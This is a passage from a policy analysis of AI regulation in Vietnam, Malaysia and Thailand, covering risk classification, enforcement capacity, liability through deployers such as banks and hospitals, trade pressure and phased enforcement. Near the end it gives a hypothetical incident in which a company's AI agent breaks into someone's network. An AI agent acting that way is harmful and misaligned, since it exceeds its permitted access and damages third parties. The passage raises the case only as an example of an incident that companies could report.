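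Decree 142 already largely matches this position. It classifies AI systems, and classifies a model only when the model is a component of a particular system, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low*. The final high-risk list also partly matches what the groups wanted. They had argued that software which merely supports a human decision should generally not be high-risk, and many entries on the list apply only when the AI output is the sole basis for a decision. The groups' letter may have influenced that condition, but the ministries may have written it before the letter arrived.

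Tech Policy Press' *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* reports that Vietnamese companies feared delays and paperwork, especially for small start-ups. The law helps these firms pay for conformity assessment and gives them free sample documents and self-assessment tools. This support addresses part of the complaint without weakening the duties, provided the money arrives before the deadlines.

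### Malaysia's later date

Malaysia's delay comes earlier, before it has a law to enforce. On 10 September 2026, the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, expected to table the AI Governance Bill "this quarter" or in the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). By 5 October, The Star reported, he expected to table it early in 2027.

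A delay of a few months is ordinary for a bill whose public consultation ended only in the summer, but it pushes back everything that depends on the bill, including the AI authority, its codes for each sector and any duty to report near misses. The government also has to create and staff the new authority, which makes a quick start after passage, like that of Malaysia's cybersecurity Act, less likely.

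### What regulators have to work with

The table compares the means of enforcement in the three countries that have written or proposed AI laws with those for the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The Thai and Malaysian texts it covers have no legal force.

| Means | Vietnam's law | Thailand's draft | Malaysia's proposal | EU rules on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead authority | Ministry of Science and Technology | A national committee and a supervisory office | A new AI authority | The AI Office |
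| Outside assessment | Registered or recognised bodies, for some high-risk systems | Left largely to later rules | The authority would supervise assessments | The AI Office can commission evaluations |
| Technical standards | Equivalent international standards accepted | The committee would announce them | Codes for each sector, still unwritten | A code of practice, but no formal standard |
| Hold on a foreign company | A contact point for providers of high-risk systems; a local presence if certification is compulsory | A local coordinator for foreign providers | Unclear | A representative in the EU, and limits on market access |

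Staff numbers would be the most useful comparison, but few are available. Vietnam's law puts the science ministry in charge, gives other ministries a role and makes provincial governments responsible locally, but sets no budget or headcount for inspectors. It also creates an AI fund, whose stated priorities are infrastructure, research, companies and training, not inspection. A small office can quickly receive more complaints than it can handle. Thailand's data protection regulator had recorded 2,672 complaints by January 2026, according to Tilleke & Gibbins.

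A shortage of assessment bodies holds up companies that want to obey the law, unlike a shortage of inspectors, which lets violators escape notice. A high-risk system that needs outside certification cannot legally go into use until it has passed, so CCIA was right to worry about this shortage. The law encourages mutual recognition of assessment results with other countries, so Vietnam could accept foreign certificates while its own assessors gain experience.

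Accepting international standards also saves time, but not all of them measure what a model can do. The American business groups recommended ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. A company can meet it with good procedures, responsible staff and regular reviews. The standard doesn't test whether a particular model can write malware.

Vietnam has the weakest hold over the foreign companies that matter most for frontier safety, those that develop the underlying models. Providers of high-risk systems must have a contact point in Vietnam. Suppose a firm in Hanoi builds a customer-service chatbot on a Californian company's model and sells it under its own name. The Hanoi firm is the provider, and the chatbot is at most medium-risk. The Californian company is only a developer, so it doesn't have to name anyone in Vietnam to answer the ministry's questions. The ministry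 can suspend the chatbot, but the same model will remain available through hundreds of other products.

### Holding the bank or hospital responsible

Kashyap proposes that regulators work through institutions they can already reach. A foreign supplier may ignore a letter from a regulator in Hanoi or Jakarta, but the bank or hospital that chose its software has a local office and managers, and usually a licence it could lose. The regulator would hold that institution responsible for checking the system, whether or not the country has an AI law.

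The supplier would have to explain what the model is for, where it fails and which tests support those claims. The institution would then run its own tests, because good results in English don't show whether a model can read Thai medical notes or Indonesian loan files.

Kashyap would rely heavily on the contract, which would require the supplier to give advance notice of changes to the model, report incidents by a set deadline and cooperate with inspectors. It would also let the institution suspend use. If the supplier refuses to disclose something, the institution should test more, use the system for fewer tasks or do without it. A hospital in Bangkok might, for example, let an undocumented model summarise appointment letters but not interpret patients' scans.

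Such contracts are valuable in Vietnam, where a deployer must compensate people harmed by a high-risk system even if it was not at fault. It can recover the money from the provider or developer only if the parties have agreed to this. A large bank can probably negotiate such a clause, but a district hospital that accepts a supplier's standard terms may have to pay for a defect it could not see or repair.

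The proposal is persuasive as a way to stop bad loan decisions and missed diagnoses, the risks Kashyap designed it for. It uses existing regulators, can start immediately and puts the testing where the local data and patients are. It would work much less well against dangers that arise in the model itself, for three reasons.

- **Purpose.** A bank tests how a model handles loans, and probably has nobody qualified to test whether it can help with a biological weapon.
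- **Access.** Customers normally see a model with its safeguards on, so their tests can't reveal what it could do without them.
- **Missing deployers.** A criminal who uses a model directly, or downloads one and runs it at home, does so without a bank or hospital in between for a regulator to hold responsible.

A central bank could extend this method slightly by telling every licensed bank to demand the same safety documents. A developer would then face one request from a large group of customers instead of dozens of separate requests. Kashyap suggests borrowing the documentation template in the EU's code for general-purpose models, so that each bank doesn't have to write its own. The central bank could also ask for a summary of the developer's dangerous-capability tests. It would get only what the developer was willing to share, because it could restrict how banks use the model but could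 not order the developer to change it.

### Pressure from outside

**The EU's own deferrals.** Lobbyists have used European delays as an argument, as CCIA did in February, but the effect of those delays on governments is harder to establish. Vietnam kept its starting date although the European Commission had proposed a delay three months earlier, so that proposal did not determine Vietnam's timetable. Malaysia's drafters may find it easier to wait now that the EU is waiting too, but this is conjecture, and a shortage of drafting time explains a delay of a few months just as well.

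**American trade policy.** In an October 2025 joint statement on a trade framework, the United States and Vietnam agreed to address non-tariff barriers and finalise commitments on digital trade. In their May 2026 letter, the business groups cited this statement and warned that burdensome AI rules would create "avoidable friction" for American suppliers. They sent a copy to the US embassy in Hanoi. This shows that the groups used the trade talks as an argument, but not that American officials asked Vietnam to change its AI rules.

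On 20 October 2025, BSA urged the science ministry to focus obligations on high-risk AI systems, according to BSA's *Vietnam* (2025). Five weeks later, a new draft of the bill had dropped the obligations for general-purpose models. The cut fits BSA's request and would have pleased the US government, but it also fits the National Assembly committee's complaint that the bill required too much paperwork. Without drafting records, nobody outside the Vietnamese government can tell which mattered more.

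The United States still has tariff leverage despite losing in court. In early 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency powers law behind some tariffs did not authorise them, as CCIA noted. By July the United States had imposed a tariff on Vietnam under a different provision, Section 301, after an investigation into forced labour, according to Vietnam Briefing. CCIA also praised the digital commitments in Indonesia's trade agreement with the United States, but it is unclear whether they restrain Indonesia's AI rules.

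**Competition for data centres.** American companies have announced large data centres in Thailand and Malaysia, and governments plainly want more. Any claim that this competition has weakened an AI rule is conjecture. Vietnam's overall investment figures so far give little support to the warning that regulation drives investors away. Registered foreign investment there rose 74 percent in the first ten months of 2026, to $54.85 billion, according to Vietnam Briefing. That total covers every industry, so some AI companies may still have stayed away.

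Data centre operators may also care little about risk tiers, because they need land, electricity and permits, while rules on exam marking or credit scoring apply to their customers. But operators would have to carry out a rule on model security themselves. If competition for data centres weakens any item on the frontier safety checklist, it will most likely be model security.

**Reliance on American and Chinese models.** Southeast Asian countries want some autonomy in the technological contest between the United States and China, according to Eco-Business' *Southeast Asia and AI adoption*. Vietnam's law, for example, funds Vietnamese-language models and requires certain important applications to run on national infrastructure. A government could soften its rules for fear of losing access to foreign models, but nobody has documented such a case in the region.

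The fear would be more reasonable for models that companies run on their own servers, because those companies can cut off a country overnight. If anyone can download a model, local firms would keep the copies they already have even under a strict law.

### The case for enforcing in phases

Supporters of phased enforcement can fairly say that a regulator should not punish companies for missing a standard that doesn't exist. Companies would have to guess what counts as adequate testing, and inspectors would have no consistent way to judge them. Early fines would probably fall on small local firms, which are easier to reach than foreign developers and less able to hire lawyers. Even the EU, which has far more specialists than Vietnam, delayed its high-risk rules partly because standards were late. Kashyap adds that a deferral suspends only AI-specific duties, so banks and hospitals must still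 obey consumer, privacy and licensing law.

This is a strong argument for delaying conformity assessments, but a weak one for delaying duties that don't depend on a technical standard. A company can report that its agent broke into someone's network, name a contact person or keep its supplier's test results without waiting for a standards committee. Vietnam could have ended the grace period for incident reports on the day the portal opened and left the rest of the timetable unchanged.

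The argument for waiting until standards are finished is also weaker for frontier models, because the EU applied its duties to them with a code of practice but no formal standard. A government could therefore start regulating these models sooner, though it would need some people who can judge whether a developer has followed the code.

A delay is easier to defend when it has an end date and someone uses the time to prepare. Vietnam's grace periods have end dates, but Indonesia's data protection authority is more than two years late and still has no opening date. If Vietnam has neither a decree on fines nor enough assessment bodies by 1 March 2027, its government will have to choose between delaying again and applying rules that some companies can't meet and others can ignore without penalty.
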